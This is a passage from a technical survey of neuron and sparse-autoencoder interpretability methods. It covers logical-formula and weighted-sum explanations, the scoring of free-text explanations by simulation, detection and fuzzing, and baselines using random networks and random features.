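*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, asks for a more direct test for this mistake. A correct interpretation should predict what happens on inputs that keep the proposed mechanism intact but break the alternatives. For neuron 221, we could write questions about what songs mean, phrased in the style of a novel, and questions about cooking, phrased in the style of Quora. If the neuron responded only to the cooking questions, the explanation "questions about songs" would be wrong, however well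 it had scored on Quora.

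## Neurons that respond to several things

No single concept fits some neurons, such as the GoogLeNet channel that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. Even a perfectly representative dataset won't produce a good one-word label for such a neuron. Researchers can describe it with a combination of concepts or look for a different unit that is easier to describe.

### Logical formulas

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. A concept is a set of inputs, so each operation produces another set.

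| Formula | Inputs it covers | As a set |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | those that show both concepts | A ∩ B |
| A OR B | those that show at least one | A ∪ B |
| NOT A | those that don't show A | all inputs outside A |

A combination of concepts is itself a concept, so we can score it with any similarity measure or combine it with more concepts. Mu and Andreas applied this method to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize places. They used 1,105 of Broden's concepts, with the threshold and IoU from Network Dissection.

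There are about 12 billion formulas with three different concepts, if each new concept joins the formula through AND, OR or AND NOT. Beam search scores only a small fraction of them:

1. Score every single concept and keep the best B. Mu and Andreas use B = 10.
2. Extend each of these with every other concept, using each operation.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the best B.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length, then return the best one.

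For three concepts, this requires computing about 67,000 scores, but the search can discard a concept that would have been useful later. Suppose a unit responds to animals on grass and is active on 50 of 1,000 photographs, as in the earlier example. The available concepts are "dog", "grass", "sheep" and "animal".

| Formula | Photographs covered | Active photographs covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
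| dog | 100 | 30 | 0.25 |
| grass | 250 | 48 | 0.19 |
| sheep | 15 | 10 | 0.18 |
| animal | 300 | 48 | 0.16 |
| dog AND grass | 32 | 30 | 0.58 |
| (dog AND grass) OR sheep | 47 | 40 | 0.70 |
| animal AND grass | 60 | 48 | 0.77 |

With B = 1, the search keeps "dog", extends it to "dog AND grass", and ends with "(dog AND grass) OR sheep". It never tries "animal AND grass", which is shorter and scores higher, because it dropped both "animal" and "grass" in the first step. With B = 2, it also keeps "grass" and finds the better formula.

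In the ResNet-18, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 when each explanation used one concept to 0.099 when it could use up to ten. For example, Network Dissection labels channel 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for that channel has an IoU of 0.17. It includes bullrings, pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and several other sports grounds, but excludes football fields and railings.

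Mu and Andreas read the ten-concept formulas for 128 randomly chosen channels and judged 31% of the channels polysemantic. Of the other 88, 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, such as different kinds of tower. Another 28 seemed to respond to something visual that Broden has no label for. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" appears to describe vertical rails. The last 10 responded to a narrower version of a Broden concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

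### Formulas for weaker activations

These formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a channel's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide all the nonzero activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm and find a three-concept formula for each range. To save time, they first calculate an upper limit on each formula's IoU and skip the formulas that can't have the highest IoU. This reduced the formulas to score from about 40,000 to 130 per channel, and the time from over an hour to less than two minutes.

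In a ResNet-18, some channels became more specific as activation increased. Channel 455 responded to streets in every activation range, but in increasingly specific settings. Channel 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

The lowest range usually had a formula like "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of formula in untrained networks, so they treat it as the default result when activations have no clear meaning. In the ResNet-18, 93% of formulas for the lowest range were of this kind, as were 37% for the second range and almost none for the higher ranges.

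The lowest range also had the highest average IoU, 0.27, while the highest range had 0.09. But large sets overlap a great deal by chance. If a channel's activations in some range cover a random 34% of the pixels and a formula covers 54%, their IoU will be about 0.26. We can't compare IoU across ranges without knowing what IoU to expect by chance in each.

La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of channels polysemantic over the full range. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 31% because they used a stricter requirement, counting a channel as having one meaning only if the formulas for all five ranges were related. Both figures also depend on people's judgement of which concepts belong together.

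### Finding the best formula

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents the first practical search guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU. The search separates pixels with one label from pixels with several. For pixels with one label, the effect of adding a new concept is easy to calculate: OR adds the new concept's pixels, AND removes all the pixels covered so far, and AND NOT changes nothing. For pixels with several labels, the search calculates the best and worst cases.

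Together these give upper and lower limits on the IoU that a partial formula can lead to. The search drops a partial formula if its upper limit is below the lower limit of another. On Broden, the search took about 96 minutes per channel, roughly as long as an ordinary beam search. Beam searches that use such limits took about two minutes.

Beam search missed the best formula for 9% of channels in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161. The loss in IoU was usually small. For the ResNet-18 channels where the two searches found different formulas, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the new method.

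Sometimes two formulas scored equally but meant different things. Beam search described one channel as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the new method returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so both formulas cover the same pixels. They make opposite predictions about a ball pit in a dining room, and only a new picture could show which is right. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second formula because it doesn't add a condition that the dataset never tests.

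The guarantee covers only formulas up to a fixed length, built by adding one concept at a time. It also does not show whether the winning formula would win on another dataset.

### Breadth against AUROC

INVERT also searches for formulas, but it scores them by AUROC. Bykov and colleagues found that the formulas with the highest AUROC tended to cover very few images, so they added a setting for the minimum share of the dataset that a formula must cover. For neuron 88 of a ResNet18, raising this minimum gave broader formulas with lower scores.

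| Formula | Share of images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| recreational vehicle OR truck, but not pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| public transport OR motor vehicle, but not car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

Bykov and colleagues call this a trade-off between simplicity and precision. Part of the trade-off comes from AUROC, which barely falls when a label for a rare concept is too narrow. For example, if the neuron also responds to fire engines, leaving them out of the first formula barely lowers its AUROC.

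If we assume that activations follow bell curves of equal width for images that match a formula and images that don't, the three formulas' correlations would be about 0.13, 0.17 and 0.16. The narrowest formula would rank last by correlation, so the AUROC figures alone are not a good reason to prefer it.

### When a formula becomes a list

Adding concepts to a formula can raise its IoU even if they contribute little to our understanding. Suppose the current IoU is i / u, and adding a concept with OR would cover Δi more active pixels and Δe more inactive ones. The new IoU is

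(i + Δi) / (u + Δe)

Adding a concept raises the IoU whenever Δi / Δe is greater than i / u, where i / u is the current IoU and Δi and Δe are the numbers of active and inactive pixels the concept adds. If the IoU is 0.06, a new concept helps as long as it adds more than 6 active pixels for every 100 inactive ones. The search can try over a thousand concepts at each step, so it has many chances to find one that helps.

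Mu and Andreas found that 42% of the one-concept labels in their ResNet-18 were unique to one channel, compared with 97% of three-concept formulas and all ten-concept formulas. They interpret this as evidence that the channels are specialized. But two channels that have the same function could also get different long formulas, because small differences in their activations could change the last few concepts.

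A long formula explains more than a list does if it suggests a shorter description that also applies to new cases. For example, the description "sports ground" predicts that channel 106 will respond to cricket grounds, which the formula doesn't mention. If the channel didn't respond to them, that would be evidence against the description, and the channel's failure to respond to football fields already needs an explanation. Similarly, if the channel for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" really responds to vertical rails, it should also respond to prison bars.

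There may be no description of a polysemantic neuron shorter than a list of the things it responds to, but such a list can still be useful. Mu and Andreas found a channel that contributes to the answer "clean room" but also responds to igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the model's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The other models they tried did not make this mistake, so the list had revealed a weakness specific to that network.

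We can test whether each concept in a list belongs there by finding the formula on half of the images, scoring it on the other half, and removing any concept that doesn't improve the second score. This protects against chance matches, but it doesn't measure whether a reader will understand the formula. La Rosa and Gilpin note that researchers usually stop at about three concepts because longer formulas don't help users.

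### Weighted sums of concepts

A logical formula predicts only whether a neuron is active. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, predict how strongly it activates, using a weighted sum:

s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

Here P(c | x) is the probability that input x shows concept c. If a neuron's explanation is 3 × snow + 1 × dog, the predicted activation is 3 for a snowy hill, 1 for a dog on a sofa and 4 for a dog in the snow. The formula "snow OR dog" would give the same prediction for all three pictures.

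They cover the whole range because weak activations matter to the network's output. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2% of images with the highest activations accounted for 1.5% of a channel's total effect on average. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng first fit a regression to the neuron's activations, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They then build the explanation one concept at a time. At each step, they try the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and add the one that most improves the prediction. They stop at ten concepts or when the improvement becomes too small. The concept probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, the model that matches images with text. They use 70% of the images to find the explanation,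 10% for tuning and 20% for the final score.

For example, earlier methods found only that neuron 136 in the last block of the ResNet-50 responds to snow. The new explanation starts with snowmobiles, skis and sleds, which dominate the neuron's highest activations, but the neuron also responds to dogs at lower levels.

Oikarinen and Weng score an explanation by using a second SigLIP model to estimate which concepts each test image shows, then calculating the correlation between the activations predicted from the explanation and the neuron's actual activations.

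| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum, human labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 (places) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The weighted sums do about twice as well as single-concept labels, but they can use up to ten concepts. The SigLIP version might also benefit from a judge that resembles it, although it kept its lead when Oikarinen and Weng replaced the judge with a different kind of model.

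Even the best result, a correlation of 0.38, accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activations. In a harder test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the neuron's average scores 0. The weighted sums scored 0.07 on the ResNet-50, compared with 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect.

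Oikarinen and Weng argue that weighted sums are better than logical formulas because they keep the strength of the activation and are faster to find, taking about four seconds per neuron. They also think La Rosa and colleagues' explanations are too hard to understand, since each neuron gets five formulas with 15 concepts in total.

Logical formulas still have an advantage when concepts interact. For the unit that responds to animals on grass, "animal AND grass" correlates at 0.87 with whether the unit is active. The best weighted sum of "animal" and "grass" reaches only 0.52, because it must also predict some response to animals indoors and to empty lawns. A weighted sum could include "animal on grass" as a single concept only if it were already on the list of concepts.

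*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a neuron in a language model with a separate sentence for each group of related texts that strongly activate it. It found an average of about two groups per neuron in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and about five in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Groups of neurons and learned features

We can describe a different unit instead of giving a neuron a longer description. SAE features are the most common choice. Another is a group of neurons, which can be more specific than its members. Zhang and colleagues treat a group's region as the overlap of its members' regions, so it contains only inputs that activate every neuron in the group. If one neuron fires on dogs and cars and another on dogs and sheep, both fire on dogs. A photograph of a sheep beside a car might also activate both, so the overlap may include images without dogs.

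Groups also provide many more units. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, although many pairs may have no useful overlap. Adding a neuron to a group can only shrink the group's region, which can increase precision but never recall.

A group of neurons can also match some concepts that no single ReLU unit can, because each neuron only has to exclude some of the inputs that don't show the concept. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of inputs, a group can match a concept exactly if no input that lacks the concept lies inside the convex hull of the inputs that show it.

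This still leaves concepts that no group of such units can match. Suppose activations for huskies lie in the middle of those for other dogs. Any overlap that includes all the other dogs then also includes the huskies, so no group can represent "dog other than a husky". Zhang and colleagues conclude that dividing features into narrower ones can reduce polysemanticity but can't always remove it. The theorem doesn't show how often the activations for real concepts are arranged this way.

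### Evidence for single neurons

Researchers adopted SAE features partly because they expected a computation to involve fewer features than neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on circuits, small sets of units that together perform a task. In their main task, the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents".

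They measured m, the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that all units have their average activations. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 preserves the model's full preference for the correct verb. They also checked that removing the circuit from the full model eliminated this preference.

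In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests, about as few units as with SAE features. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured SAEs. First, earlier studies used the entries of the MLP block's output vector as their "neurons". The block produces this vector by mixing its neurons' activations through a second matrix, and circuits made from the vector's entries needed about 100 times as many units. Second, the earlier studies used a less accurate method to estimate which units matter. The remaining difference disappeared with a more accurate one.

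Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 neurons formed six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". When they weakened the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top answer. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

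These results show that a task can depend on few neurons, but not that each neuron has only one meaning. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and chemical formulas could belong to the verb circuit, and sentences about parents and athletes would never reveal its response to formulas. The 23 neurons in the Dallas example are also a hand-picked minority, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that circuits still contain too many neurons for people to interpret easily.

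Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Transcoders resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. Each transcoder feature has one direction that determines when it activates and another that determines what it adds to the output. They call it a neuron feature if both directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single neuron.

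In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest, but they were rare in early layers. They were more reproducible than other features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with 256,000 features twice from different random starting points, only about 20,400 features appeared both times, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. Since the other 7,800 also reappeared, transcoders seem to find some stable structure that doesn't match single neurons.

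Learned features did better in other tests. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they became harder to interpret when the test included weaker activations. Transcoder features also represented specific two-word phrases much better than neurons did. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best unit for each of 1,500 phrases and looked at the text that activated it most. That text contained the phrase for 76% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons.

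In one example, the model used three polysemantic neurons to translate the Russian word for "red", while the transcoder had features specifically for "red" that combined two to four neurons. Neurons are a reasonable first choice for later layers and strong activations, and they don't require training another network. Learned features are more useful for rare, specific concepts and for separating a neuron's different meanings, but it is worth checking that they reappear when the transcoder is retrained.

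### One word with several meanings

Some neurons may look polysemantic because they respond to a word that has several meanings. If a neuron fires on "bank" in sentences about lenders and about rivers, we could say it mixes two concepts or it detects the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared these possibilities using 407 words in nine language models. It measured how similar neurons' activations were for the same word with different meanings, and for different words with the same meaning.

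In all nine models, activations were more similar when the word was the same than when the meaning was the same. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning. The difference shrank in GPT-2's later layers, as we would expect if the model gradually determines which meaning applies.

SAEs didn't remove the effect. Depending on the layer and model, between 18% and 36% of the features active on these words responded about equally to both meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa single out a GPT-2 feature that did this for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "win". They say it encodes the form of words, but it is active on 47.5% of all inputs, which makes it a poor detector of any particular word.

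Whether the "bank" neuron is polysemantic depends on the candidate concepts. It has two meanings if the candidates are only "lender" and "riverside", but one if they also include "the word 'bank'". Adding word forms to the candidates would make fewer neurons look polysemantic, but perhaps not many fewer. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted a standard polysemanticity score for GPT-2 neurons that detect word forms, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one layer, and 10.4% on average across layers, no longer counted as polysemantic. They consider this a conservative estimate because the adjustment covered only the 50 clearest detectors for each word.

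## Testing explanations written in plain language

Neuron explanations can come from a list of candidates, but language models now write many of them as free text, such as "the word 'bank' in passages about rivers". No dataset has labels for that concept, so scoring the explanation requires first deciding which inputs it covers.

### A sentence and a judge

A judge J, which can be a person or a model, decides whether the sentence s applies to each input x. J(s, x) is 1 if the judge thinks it applies, 0 if not, or a number in between. With s fixed, J(s, ·) is a function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, and Yan and colleagues define a concept as such a function. We can then compute sim(f, J(s, ·)) with any similarity measure.

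The score therefore depends on the judge as well as the explanation. Suppose a unit fires only on Portuguese text and the explanation is "Portuguese text". If the judge mistakes Galician for Portuguese, the explanation loses points even though it is correct. A wrong explanation can also gain points if the judge and the unit make the same mistake, as in the example of the hospital markings.

### Predicting the activations

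Bills and colleagues (2023) test explanations with a method called simulation. One language model reads passages along with the neuron's activations on them and writes an explanation. A second model, the judge, sees only the explanation and the text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

For example, a model might use the explanation "plural nouns" to predict a neuron's activations on the five words of "Two dogs chased the foxes". If it predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10, and the real activations are 0, 6, 0, 0 and 2, the correlation is 0.84. The explanation identifies the right words but doesn't account for the neuron activating less on "foxes" than on "dogs". Of the common text-based scores, only simulation tests whether an explanation predicts such differences in activation strength.

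EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source interpretability tools, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. Its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or about a tenth of a cent per feature.

### Asking which texts activate the unit

The pipeline that takes less compute gives the judge simpler tasks. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes several scores, including detection, in which the judge reads the explanation and several texts and picks out the texts that should activate the unit. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical version in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each SAE feature from up to 15 of its top-activating passages. A separate copy then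 judged 100 passages, 50 that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 that did not. The score was the share it classified correctly. Other studies report AUROC, which equals this share when the judge answers only yes or no and half of the passages are positive.

In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the unit. Most SAE features are inactive on almost every token, so simulating them mainly means finding the active tokens. Paulo and colleagues say this is why fuzzing correlates with simulation better than their other scores do.

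Detection and fuzzing can give the same explanation different scores. Suppose a feature fires on "the", but only in legal contracts, and the explanation is "the word 'the'". In fuzzing, the judge accepts passages where "the" is marked and rejects those where another word is marked, so the explanation scores very well. In detection, almost every passage contains "the", so the judge accepts nearly all of them and the score is close to 0.5. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores to find explanations that identify the right tokens but leave out the context.

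A third score, surprisal, is based on how much better a language model predicts a text when given the explanation, so it needs no answers from the judge. A good explanation should help more with texts that activate the unit than with other texts, and the score is the AUROC for separating these two groups by the improvement.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that the details of the pipeline dominate the variation in scores. These details are easy to get wrong. For example, the detection prompt reproduced in the paper asks for a 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled", although only fuzzing marks any tokens.

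Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured the noise in the version of this test used by SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Five runs on the same SAE with different random seeds gave an average score of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004, so the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs three times each. The label score couldn't reliably distinguish the designs because it changed too much when the same design was retrained or scored at another point in training.

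These scores are averages over many features, and the score of a single explanation is much noisier. If the judge classifies 84 of 100 passages correctly, the standard error is about 0.04, so the scores of two explanations tested on separate sets of 100 passages would have to differ by about 0.10 for the difference to be statistically significant.

### Generating images from the sentence

For vision models, *CoSy* (Kopf et al., 2024) gives the explanation to an image generator and runs the resulting images through the network, along with a control set of natural images, usually from the validation data. If the explanation is right, the generated images should activate the neuron more than the control images do. The main score is the AUROC for telling generated from control images by the neuron's activation. Zaigrajew and colleagues also describe CoSy's second score, which is the average activation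 on generated images minus the average on control images, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. If the control activations average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the activations on generated images average 0.5, this score is 3.

Generating images makes it possible to test "a red kite tangled in a tree" without finding photographs of one. But if the generator draws a bird of prey instead of a toy, the test is about the wrong concept. The generated images also differ from the control set in being synthetic, so a neuron that responds to the smooth textures typical of generated images would score well with almost any explanation. We could check for this by adding generated images of unrelated things to the control set.

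Like AUROC, the test is also weak at detecting labels that are too narrow, so it can't show what the explanation leaves out. This weakness may be one reason the labels of Zaigrajew and colleagues did much better on AUROC than on correlation.

### Paying people to judge

Using human raters avoids relying on one poorly understood network to explain another, but people make mistakes too. In *Beyond Top Activations*, online workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an explanation with 15 images at a time and selected the images that matched it. They were wrong about 23% of the time.

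Labelling errors distort results most when the concept is rare. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show pangolins, and a rater marks about 8 of those and about 228 of the others as pangolins, a perfect pangolin detector would have a correlation of only 0.13 with the ratings.

The remedy is to combine several ratings using Bayes' rule. If 5% of images show the concept, and three raters who are each wrong 23% of the time all say yes, the probability that the image shows it is

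(0.05 × 0.77³) / (0.05 × 0.77³ + 0.95 × 0.23³) = 0.66

If only two of the three say yes, the probability is 0.15. A majority vote would treat both images as definite examples. The prior probability can come from SigLIP, the image–text model, instead of being 5% for every image. The result then combines human and machine judgement.

The study also used SigLIP to choose which images to show. This reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about 13, not the 30 that Oikarinen and colleagues had first estimated. Together, SigLIP and the Bayesian method lowered the estimated cost from about $90,000 to $2,160. The smaller sum covered ratings of 1,000 explanations, from five methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two networks. Three people rated each of 180 images per explanation.

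Oikarinen and Weng's weighted-sum method, restricted to one concept per neuron, did best, but its average correlation was only about 0.2, so its explanations account for roughly 4% of the variation in activations. Two newer methods based on large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, didn't beat simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to their focus on the images that activate a neuron most, which made their explanations too specific.

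The winning method learns its labels from SigLIP, which also supplied the prior probabilities, so the comparison may favour that method. With the same prior for every image, its average correlation on the vision transformer fell from 0.245 to 0.102, and was no longer statistically significantly higher than CLIP-Dissect's 0.093. The method still came first on both networks, but its lead depends on how much we trust SigLIP.

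### Looking for counterexamples

As with the label "politician", whether a test reveals a mistake can depend on the negative inputs. If a feature fires only on sentences about tennis, the explanation "sport" will get a high detection score against random sentences, but only 0.50 if all the negative sentences are about other sports.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, build this harder test by looking for negative sentences that are similar to the positive ones. The test exposed biases in existing methods, whose explanations tend to be too broad. They also write each explanation as separate components, so that it can cover a feature with several meanings, and use a tree search to refine it step by step. They report that both changes improve explanations.

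Counterexamples are particularly useful for testing abstract labels. Researchers can look for "reasoning" features by comparing text that works through a problem with ordinary text. But reasoning text often contains phrases like "let us" and "therefore", and a feature that responds only to these phrases would separate the two kinds of text almost as well as one that responds to reasoning. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) argues that SAEs are prone to learning such features. If a behaviour can take many forms but nearly always comes with the same few words, an SAE that has to use few features may capture the words and miss the rest of the behaviour. Testing the feature on an ordinary sentence containing "therefore", or on reasoning without any such words, would show whether it responds to the reasoning or the words.

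### Select, hypothesise and verify

Ji and colleagues build a test into the labelling method, which they call SIEVE. It has three stages:

1. **Select:** Keep neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is many times their median, because a neuron that responds about equally to everything may not have a clear function. Take the 20 images that activate each one most.
2. **Hypothesise:** Crop each image to the region that activates the neuron, group similar crops, and use CLIP to find the two concepts that best fit each group.
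3. **Verify:** Measure how often generated images of each concept strongly activate the neuron, and discard concepts that do poorly.

On ResNet-50, the final concepts activate their neurons about 1.5 times as often as those of the best earlier method. Much of this gain comes from the last step, which discards the weakest labels. Before that step, the ratio is only about 1.3. Any method would score higher if it could discard its weakest labels after seeing the scores.

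Output neurons provide a more independent check because we know their correct labels. On a scale where 1 means identical, SIEVE's labels for ResNet-50's output neurons had an average similarity of 0.455 to the class names, barely above the 0.446 for CLIP-Dissect with the same list of words. SIEVE's large gain is on the measure it uses to select labels, which doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow.

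### Agents that run the loop

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, also let a language model revise its explanation after each test. For each hypothesis, their agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the model being studied and scores the hypothesis on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and surprisal. It then proposes a revision based on the weakest results.

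The first explanation of one feature was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". In tests, the feature responded mainly to informal French, which all four revised explanations mentioned. For another feature, the agent could not choose between two explanations, computer code with equations and technical scientific writing, so it reported the feature as polysemantic.

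The overall results compare the original explanation with up to four revisions and record which ranks first.

| Model used as the agent | Original ranks first | A revision ranks first | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 64% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 79% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 17% | 83% | 60 |

The table doesn't show that a typical revision is better than the original, although Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take it as evidence of consistent improvement. There are four revisions and only one original, so a random ranking of five equally good explanations would put a revision first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to 80%, and GPT-4o mini's original explanations came first more often than expected by chance. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, using prompts that the agent had not seen while revising.

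The French example is better evidence than the table because it shows a specific mistake and the tests that corrected it. It also shows how a loop can be more useful than a one-off score, since a failed prediction suggests what to try next.

### Random networks

A good score, even on a hard test, doesn't show that the unit reflects anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features, had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters explain them, and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

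The AUROC scores for trained and random versions overlapped across the layers in the largest model, but the random versions did worse in the smallest. Another control used the trained model but replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token appeared. Its scores were near chance, so the pipeline doesn't give high scores to everything.

The control also suggests an explanation. In the other random models, a token such as "file" starts out as the same vector every time, and random layers largely preserve its difference from other vectors. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for "file", and the explanation "the word 'file'" is easy to write and judge. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy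 rose in later layers of the trained models, as we would expect if features became more abstract, but tended to stay low in the random models.

Defenders of SAEs made the same point. One commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* looked at features from random models in the paper's appendix and noted that all of these responded to single tokens. The thread also quotes a 2023 check by researchers at Anthropic, who trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token features, but couldn't find sensible interpretations for the others. They concluded that training had given the real model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone could provide.

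The two sides disagree less than the paper's title might suggest, because Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs learn something from trained models. The score measures how well an explanation predicts a feature's activations, not what the network has learned, so the label "the word 'file'" may be entirely correct even for a feature of a random network. A useful additional baseline would be the best single-token explanation for each feature. If "legal language" predicts a feature no better than "the word 'hereby'", there is little reason to prefer the more abstract label.

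### Random features

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines how strongly each feature activates, and its decoder contains the features' directions. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions keep their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
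- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine the activations stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

On 200 random features of Gemma-2-2B, explanations for the ordinary SAE had an average detection score of 0.90. The paper reports both 0.87 and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. Some of the soft-frozen SAE's features seemed quite abstract, such as expressions about future events and deadlines. The restricted SAEs also came close to the ordinary one on other standard tests, so Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

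However, the soft-frozen SAE is not very random. Directions in this model have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a new direction at right angles to the starting one, so it can still learn a lot. More importantly, label scores depend only on when a feature activates. The encoder determines this, and both decoder baselines leave the encoder free to learn.

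The frozen encoder is therefore the most relevant baseline for labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. This is still more than one might expect from random weights, so a few well-explained features are no evidence of learning. But the gap shows that the detection score can distinguish a trained encoder from a random one. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

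### One label for many units

An explanation can predict its unit's activations very well and still fit many other units equally well. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) account for this when they grade the evidence for a feature's description in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They count correct predictions on new positive and negative examples as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires difficult negatives and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

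*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measures how often SAE features share a label. It uses 722 features from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier study of circuits. These features have only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features share their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" is used for 101 features.

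If we pick one of the 722 features at random, identifying it takes log₂ 722 = 9.5 bits. The label provides 6.65 bits on average and leaves 2.85, the same uncertainty as choosing among about seven equally likely features.

These figures probably don't describe a typical SAE. The fifteen most common labels cover 45% of the features, and all of them are about singular and plural forms or the words "he" and "she". Researchers studying a circuit for verb agreement would collect many such features, and a random sample would be more varied. McCann acknowledges that the Gemma labels overlap more, largely because so many of the features concern related concepts, but still expects automatic labels to overlap at least as much as human ones. This hasn't been tested, and automatic explanations are often longer, which should make exact repeats rarer.

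Counting exact matches can also understate the overlap. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms", which together cover 41 features, count as three labels although they may well mean the same thing.

### A score for telling units apart

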